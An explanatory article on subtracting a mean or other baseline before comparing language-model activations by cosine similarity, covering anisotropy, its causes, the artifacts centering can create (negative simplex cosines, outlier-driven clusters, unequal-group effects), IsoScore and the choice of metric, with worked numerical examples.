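# Subtracting a Mean or Other Baseline Before Comparing Neural Network Activations

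## Why activations of different inputs look alike

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers called activation vectors, and researchers often judge how similarly the network treats two inputs by the angle between their vectors. In many language models, this angle is small for almost any pair of inputs because the vectors share a large common component. Researchers usually correct for this by mean-centering, which means subtracting the average vector of all the inputs in a comparison from each input's vector. Some subtract a different baseline, such as the average over a large body of text.

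A small study of the language model GPT-2, posted on the forum LessWrong by an independent researcher, is a simple example. The researcher had noticed that chatbots hedge on politically controversial topics, and wondered whether the training that turns a language model into a chatbot creates a distinct representation of such topics or amplifies one the model already has. GPT-2 has not had this training, and its internals are open to anyone. The researcher wrote 20 prompts of the form "[Thing] is", such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is". Five were politically controversial, five morally controversial, five neutral and abstract, and five neutral and concrete.

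GPT-2's most probable next words after prompts of the form "[Thing] is" revealed nothing of interest, and the cosine similarities between the prompts were too high across all pairs to distinguish anything. The author suspected that the shared wording was the cause, so they averaged the activations at the last position over all the prompts and subtracted that average. Signs of grouping then appeared at layer 11, GPT-2's last. The main division was between abstract, social topics and concrete, physical ones, with no sign of the expected division by controversy, and the next-word predictions still did not differ by group. The author guesses that "[Thing] is" reads more like the start of an encyclopedia article than like a political comment, so GPT-2 may sort the topics by what kind of thing they are.

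The author acknowledges that five prompts per group is few, that all 20 follow one template, and that they differ in token count (mostly three to five), which could produce groups unrelated to meaning. The post also describes signs of grouping without measuring how well the groups separate. Still, the result is typical of the method, in that similarities are uniformly high before the subtraction and groups appear after it. Whether to believe the groups depends partly on what the subtraction removed.

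### Vectors, layers and angles

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector has 768 coordinates and passes through 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11 in the study above). Each layer reads the running vector, called the residual stream, and adds something to it. An activation vector recorded from the residual stream belongs to one input, one layer and one token position. Researchers often use the last position because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt.

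Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors as seen from the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity of two activation vectors x and y is x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance, ‖x − y‖, is the straight-line distance between x and y and does not depend on where the origin is. A similarity matrix lists the similarity of every input to every other, so 20 prompts give 190 distinct pairs.

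A large shared component can make activation vectors look alike even when their individual parts have nothing in common. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part m that all inputs share and an individual part d. Suppose also that the individual parts all have the same length and are perpendicular to m and to one another. The cosine between any two vectors is then ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖d‖²), which is 0.9 if m is three times as long as d and 0.99 if m is ten times as long.

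### How large the shared component is

A high average cosine between randomly chosen activation vectors is called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made it widely known by measuring the cosine between words sampled at random from different contexts, using ordinary sentences and three language models, GPT-2, BERT and ELMo. In GPT-2, the average cosine was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, then rose steeply and came close to 1 in the last layer.

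Ethayarajh's sentences followed no template, yet the activations of any two words in GPT-2's last layer pointed in nearly the same direction. The shared wording of the 20 prompts in the LessWrong study therefore cannot be the only reason their activations looked alike. Subtracting the average activation removed both what the template contributed and what GPT-2 adds to any text.

Average cosines vary widely among newer models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models from five families, using 5,000 random pairs of vectors at a time. At the layer where each model's languages overlap most, the average cosine was between 0.86 and 0.99. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports much lower values between the last vectors of different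 prompts in Llama and Mistral models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives figures for Mamba, a type of model that carries a running summary of the text called a state, using ten sentences on unrelated subjects such as cats, pizza and quantum mechanics. The right-hand column below converts each average into a ratio of lengths with the formula above, so it is only a rough guide.

| Vectors compared | Average cosine | Length of shared part relative to individual part |
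|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, random words, layers 2 to 8 (Ethayarajh) | about 0.6 | 1.2 |
| BLOOM-560M, random vectors (Holmström and colleagues) | 0.86 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random vectors (Holmström and colleagues) | 0.99 | 10 |
| Llama and Mistral, last vectors of different prompts (*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*) | about 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pythia, last vectors of different prompts (*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*) | about 0.8 | 2 |
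| Mamba, final states (*Lost in State Space*) | 0.9999 | 100 |
| Mamba, outputs averaged over tokens (*Lost in State Space*) | 0.453 | 0.9 |

The two Mamba rows come from the same model and the same sentences, so the choice of vector can matter as much as the choice of model. The choice of pairs also matters. In Llama, the similarity between different prompts stays roughly flat across layers, but earlier work found that the similarity between tokens within a single prompt rises. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* attributes this rise to the tokens' shared context.

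The mean-norm ratio is a more direct measure. It divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses it alongside the random-pair cosine. A value near 1 means one shared direction dominates, and a value near 0 means the vectors largely cancel out. If all the vectors have the same length, the average cosine over a large sample is the square of this ratio, so a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.64.

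Neither number describes how evenly the vectors spread across different directions once the mean is subtracted. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 both in Qwen3-8B and in OPT-6.7B, an older and mostly English model. But covering 98% of the variance took only 2 principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most) in Qwen3-8B, compared with 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. Some researchers use the word anisotropy for this unevenness as well as for a high average cosine, which can cause confusion. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes the two by reporting both the average cosine and IsoScore, a measure of how evenly the vectors use all available dimensions.

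A high average cosine can also leave the ranking of neighbors almost unchanged. One measure that Holmström and colleagues tested is how often a token's five nearest neighbors, by cosine, include tokens from other languages. Subtracting the mean changed this score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.003 on average. In those models, the shared component pushed the similarities into a narrow range near 1 but did not much change which vectors were closest to each other.

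### Where the shared component comes from

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) argued in *Too Much in Common* that the vectors spread out in many directions around a center that has drifted away from the origin, rather than occupying a narrow cone as Ethayarajh had described. They attributed the drift to how a language model learns its embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model compares its final activation vector h with every embedding. Training then moves the embedding of the correct token toward h and all the others away from it. Because only one of tens of thousands of tokens is correct, nearly every embedding moves in the same direction at each step, and over many steps the embeddings acquire a common component.

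Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed that this account is incomplete. The push on each wrong token is proportional to the probability p that the model gave it, and the opposite push on the correct token is proportional to 1 − p. Since the probabilities sum to one, the pushes cancel exactly, so plain gradient descent would never move the average embedding. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, divides each update by a running estimate of how large the gradients for that embedding have been. This gives rare tokens relatively larger steps, so the pushes no longer cancel.

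They tested the idea by training GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters, once with standard Adam and once with a variant that uses the same divisor for every embedding. The mean-norm ratio of the embeddings was 0.63 to 0.82 with standard Adam and 0.01 to 0.03 with the variant. This is strong causal evidence because changing only the optimizer nearly eliminated the shift. However, it concerns embeddings, not the activations inside the network. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) also traces the shift to the output embeddings, which the model uses for prediction. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so there the shift enters the residual stream at the start.

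Rare tokens cannot be the only cause, because models that read single characters or bytes should then largely escape the problem. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found high average cosines in at least one layer of each such model they tested, as they report in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. The same pattern held in transformers (the family of networks that includes GPT-2) trained on speech and in many trained on images, while most convolutional image networks, an older design, showed little of it. Even a transformer layer with random, untrained weights made its inputs slightly more alike. Godey and colleagues link this to self-attention, the step in which each token weighs the others. In BERT snapshots taken during training, the vectors that determine this weighting drifted along a shared axis, which helped the model concentrate its attention on a few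 tokens.

The same paper also tests whether layers with a longer average vector have higher average cosines. They do in several models, but the correlation was not significant for GPT-2 and some speech models. These exceptions are weaker evidence against a shared component than they may seem, because the test used the absolute length of the average vector, and a long average means little in a layer where all the vectors are long. The mean-norm ratio would have been a better measure.

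Two papers from 2026 follow this process during training. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the average activation vector because large shared values make it harder to train models at very low numerical precision. As Qwen3-0.6B trained, this average grew relative to the activations as a whole, most visibly in the early and middle layers. Both the attention step and the feed-forward step (the other main part of a layer) amplified it early in training, but later mostly the feed-forward step did. By late training, the average accounted for about 95% of the squared size of a typical extreme value in the deep layers. Such extreme values also affect comparisons, because a few large coordinates can dominate a cosine.

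Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, studied which directions training strengthens in ten language models. They identified the main directions along which activations varied early in training, then measured how much of the training signal fell along them. These directions typically received far more of the signal than an equal number of perpendicular directions, often ten times as much or more, and the effect was strongest early in training. They conclude that training makes a model anisotropic early and then preserves the anisotropy. Because they subtracted a mean from the activations before the test, their result helps explain why the remaining variation is concentrated in a few directions, as in Qwen3-8B, but explains less about why the average is so far from zero.

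The last source of similarity is the researcher's choice of inputs. All 20 prompts in the LessWrong study end in the word "is", preceded by little more than the name of a topic. The study included no activations from unrelated text, which would have helped separate the template's contribution from GPT-2's general offset. Ethayarajh's data reveal little about how much a repeated word contributes in GPT-2's last layer, because random words there already have a cosine close to 1 and the same word cannot score much higher. When he subtracted the average cosine of random words from that of the same word in different contexts, almost nothing was left, and he concluded that the vectors in that layer depend almost entirely on context.

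### Different operations called "removing the mean"

The phrase "removing the mean" is ambiguous because researchers average over different things. If the activations are arranged in a table with one row per input and one column per coordinate, mean-centering, as in the LessWrong study, subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column. This removes whatever all the inputs share.

Layer normalization, a standard step inside GPT-2, subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates, then rescales the result. This leaves most of a component shared across inputs in place. For example, if four inputs have the vectors (10, 2, 0), (10, 0, 2), (10, −2, 0) and (10, 0, −2), the cosine between the first two is 0.96. Subtracting each vector's own average lowers it only to 0.93, while subtracting the average of the four vectors lowers it to 0. Layer normalization can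 also make inputs look more alike, because its final step adds the same learned vector to every input.

The `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module in TransformerLens, the library the LessWrong author used, can adjust a model's weights so that what the layers add to the residual stream averages zero across its coordinates. A researcher who reads that the activations have zero mean may wrongly assume that the component shared across inputs is gone.

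Pearson correlation subtracts a mean by definition, but which mean depends on what the researcher correlates. Correlating two activation vectors coordinate by coordinate removes each vector's own average, as layer normalization does. Holmström and colleagues include a measure that instead takes one coordinate at a time and correlates its values over many sentences in two languages. This removes the coordinate's average over the sentences, so a constant offset shared by all inputs does not affect the score.

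Pooling also takes a mean but doesn't subtract it. *LinguaMap* (2026), for instance, compares English prompts with their translations by averaging all the token vectors in each prompt into one vector. Averaging leaves the component the tokens share unchanged, while their differences partly cancel. Pooled vectors can therefore look more alike than the original token vectors, and removing the shared component still requires subtracting a baseline afterwards.

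## What subtraction does to distances, angles and clusters

Subtracting the same baseline b from every activation shifts all the points equally. Euclidean distances stay the same because b cancels when one shifted point is subtracted from another, giving (x − b) − (y − b) = x − y. Angles change because they are measured from the origin, which does not move with the points. Workshop slides from MRC CBU (2014), a brain research unit in Cambridge, make the same point about Euclidean distance in brain recordings and add that correlation distance (one minus the Pearson correlation) stays the same when a pattern is scaled up or down.

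Clustering methods that rely on distance therefore give the same result before and after subtraction. K-means, for example, assigns each point to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. If the starting centers are shifted along with the points, k-means finds the same clusters. Methods that cluster by cosine can find different clusters after subtraction. If groups appear in a table of cosines only after mean-centering, the raw Euclidean distances are worth checking, because they contain the same information and centering doesn't change them.

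Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare raw cosines to the view of a distant galaxy, whose stars lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. They study sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of reusable directions. One variant starts from k-means cluster centers. Centering reduced the average cosine between these cluster centers from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160M and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the image model DINOv2. Without centering, two autoencoders can seem to agree merely because the directions in both stay close to the mean.

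The dot products show what happens to each pair. Call the activation vectors x₁ to xₙ, their average m, and the centered vectors dᵢ = xᵢ − m. Then:

dᵢ · dⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ − xᵢ · m − xⱼ · m + ‖m‖²

The term xᵢ · m is the average dot product of item i with all the items, including itself, and ‖m‖² is the average of the whole table of dot products. Mean-centering subtracts the averages of the entry's row and column from each entry in the table, then adds back the overall average. *Unified Framework for Spectral Dimensionality Reduction, Maximum Variance Unfolding, and Kernel Learning* (2021) calls this double centering and explains that it removes the freedom to shift all the points together.

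Centering makes the cosine between two prompts depend on every prompt in the set, so adding or dropping a third prompt changes it. The raw cosine depends only on the two prompts being compared.

### Why centered vectors point away from one another

Centered vectors always sum to zero, since the deviations from an average cancel. The squared length of their sum is therefore also zero, and expanding it gives:

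0 = ‖d₁ + … + dₙ‖² = (sum of all ‖dᵢ‖²) + (sum of all dᵢ · dⱼ with i ≠ j)

Subtracting the mean of n vectors makes them sum to zero. The squared length of that sum is therefore also zero, and it equals the sum of the vectors' squared lengths plus the sum of the n(n − 1) dot products between different items, counting each pair in both orders. The average dot product between different items must then be −1/(n − 1) times the average squared length. If all the centered vectors have the same length, the average cosine between different items is exactly −1/(n − 1), or about −0.11 for ten items and −0.05 for twenty.

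When a set has only two or three items, subtracting its mean can fix the cosines regardless of the data. With two items, d₁ is half of x₁ − x₂ and d₂ is its opposite, so the cosine is −1 whether the items are nearly identical or completely different. With three items of equal centered length, every pair has a cosine of −0.5, so the three always form an equilateral triangle. With equal centered lengths, it takes at least four items for the cosines to vary.

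Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, says this identity misled him. He had sorted the tokens of language models into ten categories and found an average cosine of about −0.10 between the centered category means. This is close to −0.111, the value for a perfect simplex, in which all the points are equally far apart. He took the match as a sign that training had produced a simplex, but random groupings of the same tokens matched as well or better. He withdrew the earlier paper before review and advises against using the average cosine as evidence of a simplex.

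The simplex he was looking for comes from image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven datasets, and continued after the networks had stopped making errors on their training images. The centered class means moved toward equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes, the widest separation that centered vectors at equal angles can have. The paper tracked how much the lengths varied, how much the cosines varied from pair to pair, and how far a typical cosine was from −1/(C − 1). All three fell during training, which the identity alone cannot explain because it only constrains the average.

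However, even a small spread of cosines needs a comparison. Suppose k category means are all at distance D from one another. Centered dot products depend only on distances, so by symmetry they are the same for every pair. Each centered mean has squared length D²(k − 1)/(2k), and each pair has dot product −D²/(2k), so the cosine is −1/(k − 1). Equally spaced means therefore form a simplex around their center, even if they were perpendicular before centering. In that case, centering changes their cosines from 0 to −1/(k − 1), so categories with nothing in common look like partial opposites.

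In a high-dimensional space, unrelated vectors of similar length are roughly the same distance from one another. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so four random vectors of equal length form a nearly perfect tetrahedron after centering. If a model represents four categories as unrelated, their means should also form a tetrahedron, even if training did not push them apart.

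The average cosine must be negative only if the baseline is the mean of the same items being compared. If the baseline comes from other text, the vectors need not sum to zero, so their average cosine can also be zero or positive.

### When the order of similarities survives

Under two conditions, mean-centering only changes the scale. The deviations dᵢ must all have the same length, ‖d‖, and must all be perpendicular to the mean. Let f be the fraction of each vector's squared length that belongs to the mean, f = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖d‖²). Then:

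centered cosine = (raw cosine − f) / (1 − f)

The same linear formula applies to every pair, so centering doesn't change the ranking of pairs by similarity. It changes only the size of the differences between them, which become 50 times as large if f is 0.98. This makes a colored table of similarities easier to read, but it doesn't help a method that uses only the ranking, such as nearest-neighbor search. Holmström and colleagues found that centering barely changed which tokens were neighbors, as one would expect if these conditions nearly held in their models.

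Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, worked out a more general case for studies of scientific citation. Subtracting a vector's own average, as the Pearson correlation does, amounts to removing its component along one fixed direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. If αᵢ is the cosine between item i and the removed direction, their formula becomes:

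cosine after removal = (raw cosine − αᵢαⱼ) / (√(1 − αᵢ²) √(1 − αⱼ²))

The same formula applies to mean-centering as long as the deviations are perpendicular to the mean. If α is the same for all items, the formula reduces to the straight line above. If α varies, each pair has its own line, so the points in a plot of centered against raw cosines scatter. In data on 24 researchers, a raw cosine of 0.2 could correspond under the formula to a correlation anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.14.

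When deviations from the mean differ in length, centering can reverse which of two pairs has the higher cosine. Suppose the mean of a large set has squared length 100, and four items have deviations perpendicular to it. Two of the deviations have squared length 25 and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. The other two have squared length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The raw cosine is 112.5/125 = 0.90 for the first pair of items and 100/101 = 0.99 for the second. After centering, the cosines are 0.5 and 0. The raw cosine is higher for the second pair because both its items are close to the mean, whereas centered cosines do not depend on an item's distance from the mean.

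The order can also change if the items contain different amounts of the shared component. Suppose the mean has length 10, and each item also has a part of length 1 that is perpendicular to everything else. Half of the items contain 10% more of the shared component than average, and half contain 10% less. The raw cosines are all between 0.988 and 0.992. Subtracting the mean leaves +1 unit of the shared direction in the first half and −1 unit in the second. In a large set, the cosine is then about 0.5 for two items from the same half and about −0.5 for two from different halves.

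These two clusters reflect a real difference, but it may be an uninteresting one. Anything that changes the strength of the shared component, perhaps prompt length, could produce them. Mean-centering removes the component's average strength but leaves the variation in that strength.

### Four equal groups

The first full example has twenty prompts in four groups of five, a design similar to that of the GPT-2 study. Each activation is the sum of a part shared by all prompts (squared length 98), a part shared by its group (squared length 1) and a part of its own (squared length 1). All these parts are perpendicular to one another. Each activation therefore has squared length 100, and the raw cosine is 99/100 = 0.99 within a group and 98/100 = 0.98 between groups, a difference few readers would notice in a table.

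The mean contains the whole shared part, a quarter of each group part and a twentieth of each individual part. Subtracting it has the following effects:

- The shared part disappears.
- The group part now has squared length 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Its dot product with another group's part goes from 0 to −0.25.
- The individual part now has squared length 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Its dot product with another prompt's part goes from 0 to −0.05.

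Each centered vector has squared length 0.75 + 0.95 = 1.70. Two prompts in the same group have a dot product of 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 and a cosine of 0.41. Two prompts in different groups have a dot product of −0.25 − 0.05 = −0.30 and a cosine of −0.18.

The gap between within-group and between-group pairs has grown from 0.01 to 0.59, and here it reflects a real grouping. Both conditions for a change of scale hold, with f = 0.983, so the order is unchanged. The groups were already present in the raw distances, with a squared distance of 2 within a group and 4 between groups.

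The value of −0.18 between groups is negative because the sample mean was subtracted, not because the model contrasts the groups. The sample mean contains the part all groups share plus a little of what is specific to each group, and removing that extra bit makes unrelated groups look opposed. Subtracting only the shared part, if it were known, would have given 0.5 within groups and 0 between them.

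### Unequal groups

Now suppose the same twenty prompts fall into two groups, one of 15 and one of 5, with all lengths unchanged. The groups in the GPT-2 study would have been about these sizes if the model had simply split the prompts into abstract and concrete topics. The raw cosine is set to 0.99 within each group, so the two are equally coherent, and to 0.98 between them.

The mean now contains three quarters of the large group's part and one quarter of the small group's. After subtracting it, the group part has a squared length of 0.125 for prompts in the large group and 1.125, nine times as much, for prompts in the small group. Adding the individual parts as before gives a cosine of 0.075/1.075 = 0.07 within the large group and 1.075/2.075 = 0.52 within the small one. The table shows how these values depend on the group sizes.

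| Sizes of the two groups | Cosine within the first | Cosine within the second | Cosine between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.07 | 0.52 | −0.28 |
| 18 and 2 | −0.03 | 0.61 | −0.15 |

In the last row, the members of the large group no longer look at all similar to each other, although they have as much in common as the two members of the small group. The large group lies close to the mean because it makes up most of the items averaged. Unequal group sizes therefore predictably produce a tight cluster of rare items next to a diffuse mass of common ones.

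If the groups are known in advance, one remedy is to subtract the average of the group means. With groups of 15 and 5, this gives cosines of 0.33 and 0.27. This doesn't help someone who centers the data in order to discover the groups.

Group offsets can also keep similarities high after centering. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compares average text embeddings from successive times in April and May. The cosine between one time and the next fell from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39 after subtracting the overall mean. Some positive similarity can persist even between distant times, and the paper notes that April and May may have slightly different centers. In that case, all the April vectors share an offset from the overall mean, like the members of a group in the examples above. One of the paper's checks uses a separate mean for each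 month.

### One outlier and a false cluster

A single unusual item can distort the comparison more than unequal groups can. For example, if nineteen vectors have length 1, one has length 10, and all are perpendicular to one another, the raw cosine between any two is 0, so no two items are similar.

The mean is the sum of all twenty vectors divided by 20, so its squared length is (19 + 100)/400 = 0.2975, most of which comes from the outlier. For any two of the nineteen ordinary vectors, the double-centering formula gives a dot product of 0 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.2975 = 0.1975. Each has squared length 1 − 0.1 + 0.2975 = 1.1975 after centering, so the cosine between them is 0.16. Each has a cosine of −0.46 with the centered outlier.

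The nineteen now look like a loose cluster pointing away from the outlier, but only because the subtraction added the same negative multiple of the outlier to each of them. The effect grows with the outlier's length. At length 20, the nineteen would have a cosine of 0.49 with one another, compared with −0.06 without the outlier. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging solves the problem here, because all twenty then contribute equally to the mean and every pair ends up with a cosine of −0.05.

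The example also shows why the rule about the average cosine requires vectors of equal length. The centered vectors sum to zero, so their average dot product must be negative. Here, the pairs that include the outlier contribute large negative dot products. Cosines divide by length, which removes the extra weight of those pairs, and the average cosine over all 190 pairs is +0.10.

Euclidean distances can also be misread, although they do not create this cluster. Each of the nineteen is at a squared distance of 2 from the others and 101 from the outlier. K-means with two clusters would put the outlier in one and the nineteen in the other, with or without subtraction. Removing the outlier makes it clearer whether the nineteen belong together.

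### Why an average near zero does not mean an even spread

Almost any large centered set of activations has an average cosine near zero, whether or not the activations are isotropic (varying equally in all directions). Researchers sometimes take a near-zero average as a sign that centering has made the activations isotropic. Brzozowski and Chung, for instance, describe their near-zero averages as consistent with an isotropic arrangement, which is true but does not show that the arrangement is isotropic.

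*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) shows that clouds of points with very different shapes can all have an average cosine close to zero when they are centered at zero. Its three example clouds are two-dimensional, with a variance of 1 along one axis and 1, 3 or 75 along the other, so the first is round and the third is almost a line. In a long thin cloud, two points on the same side have a cosine near 1 and two on opposite sides have a cosine near −1, and these values cancel out in the average.

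Their alternative, IsoScore, looks only at the variances along the principal components, so it ignores the mean by design. They rescale the list of variances to a standard length and measure how far it is from a list in which all entries are equal. With some algebra, their steps reduce to a short formula. If the variances are λ₁ to λₚ in p dimensions, then:

k = (λ₁ + … + λₚ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₚ²) and IsoScore = (k − 1)/(p − 1)

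The number k is roughly the number of dimensions in which the points vary substantially. It equals p if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one variance is above zero. For the three clouds, k is 2, 1.6 and 1.03.

Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector ranged from −32 to 198, which helps explain why raw cosines are so high. IsoScore was below 0.18 in every layer of the four language models they tested. It did not decline noticeably from early to late layers, contrary to what other researchers had concluded from average cosines. Centering would not change these IsoScores.

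In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) report that a training penalty on the average cosine changed the activations' mean but not how evenly they spread. Other researchers had proposed this penalty as a way to make activations isotropic. The paper also states that the average cosine is 0 for any zero-mean data, whatever its shape. The outlier example shows that this can fail when lengths differ a lot, but even then the average cosine still doesn't measure spread.

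Rudman and Eickhoff show that IsoScore comes out too low when there are fewer points than dimensions. After centering, the activations from twenty prompts span at most 19 dimensions, so in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space their IsoScore cannot exceed 18/767, or about 0.02, even if GPT-2 uses all its dimensions equally.

Activations that vary more in some directions than in others can also appear clustered. Abrahao ran k-means on the average activations for different tokens, and the resulting clusters scored 20 to 31 times better than shuffled ones on a measure of tightness. K-means still scored 12 to 25 times better than shuffling on random data with the same variances and correlations but no linguistic content. It divides any elongated cloud of points into compact pieces, whichever baseline is subtracted.

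### Why noise grows along with the signal

In the example with four groups, centering increased a difference of 0.01 between cosines to about 59 times its original size. It would increase any other difference of that size by the same factor, whether or not the difference is relevant to the question. A network normally produces the same activation each time it reads the same prompt, so noise here mostly means irrelevant variation, such as in word choice or token count.

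Rounding can matter too. Rounding to bfloat16, a 16-bit format many models use, can change each coordinate by up to 0.4%. In the Mamba states, the shared part is about 100 times as long as the individual part, so rounding errors are no longer negligible after the shared part is subtracted.

After centering, the similarity of two activations from the same category depends on how much of the variance lies between categories. If V is the variance between categories and W the variance within them, the cosine between the two activations is roughly V/(V + W), provided that lengths do not vary much. Abrahao measured the between-category share of the variance in 14 language models, using ten categories of tokens. It was 4 to 12% in 13 of the models and 28% in GPT-2 XL. Most of the remaining variance was in the same token's activation from one context to another. In those 13 models, two activations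 from the same category should therefore have a centered cosine of only about 0.04 to 0.12.

Averaging reduces the noise. If categories account for 8% of the variance, two separate averages of 100 activations from the same category should have a cosine similarity of about 0.90. But averages of arbitrary groups also form neat patterns after centering, because unrelated vectors of similar length approximate a simplex. Those averages would be very short vectors, which cosine similarity cannot show because it ignores length.

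Neuroscientists, whose recordings are much noisier than model activations, can check whether categories are real or an arbitrary grouping. They split the data in half, compute the table of dissimilarities in each half, and correlate the two tables. The MRC CBU slides use such split-half tests to compare measures at high and low levels of noise, and *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compares the reliability of classifiers, Euclidean-type distances and correlations. For a language model, the two halves could be different wordings of the same topics. The tables should be similar if the categories are real, and show a new random pattern each time if the grouping is arbitrary.

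### The choice of origin and metric

The angles discussed so far are measured in the network's own coordinates. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, argues that these coordinates are partly arbitrary. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the product and therefore the network's output unchanged. But D can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the angles. Measuring cosines after applying D is equivalent to using a different metric, a rule for lengths and angles in which uᵀDᵀDv replaces the dot product of u and v.

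Cain applied such changes to two small trained image networks and adjusted the next layer to match, which left their predictions exactly the same. The cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average in a network that reads handwritten digits and by 0.05 in one that recognizes objects. In both networks, a typical image kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbors.

If the next layer computes Wh + b, subtracting a vector c from every activation h and adding Wc to b leaves the output unchanged. The choice of origin is therefore arbitrary for such a layer, and angles measured from the mean are as legitimate as angles measured from zero.

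The choice of zero is less arbitrary in transformers, because layer normalization divides each vector by a measure of its size before passing it to the next step. In many newer models, this size is proportional to the vector's distance from zero, so adding the same vector to all activations would change what the next step receives. This is a reason to take raw angles seriously, even if they are all small, but not a decisive one, because the weights that follow may ignore the shared component.

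Standardization and whitening change the metric as well as the origin. Brzozowski and Chung object to standardization because it treats the individual coordinates as meaningful, although the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. They argue that centering alone is enough to make cosines usable. Cain describes whitening, which makes the variance equal in all directions, as one possible choice of metric.

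Whitening a small sample can remove any groups in it. Suppose there are n items, no more than the number of dimensions, and after centering they span n − 1 directions, the most they can. Whitening them with their own variances and correlations then makes all of them equally far apart, with a cosine of exactly −1/(n − 1) for every pair. Twenty prompts in GPT-2 would end up equally far apart whatever they were about.

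The activations alone do not determine which origin or metric is right, because each choice gives a consistent set of angles for the same points. The choice has to be justified by the question or by the network. Subtracting the sample mean suits questions about how the sampled items differ from one another, while subtracting an average over ordinary text suits questions about how they differ from other text. Claiming that the network itself uses the resulting angles requires evidence about which information later layers use or how the output changes.

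## Which baseline is subtracted, and how it is computed

Most baselines are a single vector, usually an average, that the researcher subtracts from every activation. These averages differ in which activations they include and how much weight each one gets. Other procedures remove whole directions or rescale them.

### Averages over the inputs being compared

The simplest baseline is the sample mean, m = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. It makes sense if the question doesn't depend on anything that all the inputs share. If all 20 GPT-2 prompts in the LessWrong study had been about controversial topics, subtracting their mean would have removed whatever GPT-2 represents about controversy in general, leaving only the differences between controversies.

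If the inputs belong to known classes, a researcher can average within each class first. With C classes and class means μ₁ to μ_C, the mean of class means is:

G = (μ₁ + … + μ_C)/C

A class of 5 inputs then counts as much as a class of 15. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) use G to compute steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its output. They prefer G to the mean of a single neutral class because they consider it more stable.

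In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. Because every emotion had the same number of stories, the baseline is the same whether stories or emotions are weighted equally.

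That baseline contains everything the stories have in common, including that they are all emotional. The vector for fear therefore represents how fear differs from other emotions, and may capture little of how frightened text differs from neutral text. G also depends on the list of classes. Ten near-synonyms for sadness and one word for joy would pull it toward sadness, just as a large group pulls the sample mean toward itself.

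Subtracting G removes an irrelevant property only if every class has it to the same degree. Xenos and colleagues tested this with a dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. After they subtracted G, the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for that cluster, so they mostly pointed toward the topic instead of the intended concept.

Another option is to compare each class with the mean of all the others. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, did this for eight emotions in two Qwen models. The result is the same as subtracting G, except for length:

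μₑ − (mean of the other C − 1 class means) = C/(C − 1) × (μₑ − G)

With eight emotions, subtracting the average of the other seven emotions' means instead of the average of all eight makes each vector 8/7 as long, or 14% longer, and leaves the cosines between the vectors unchanged. With two classes, the vector becomes twice as long and equals the difference between the two class means. The length matters only if the researcher uses the vectors without rescaling them, for example in steering.

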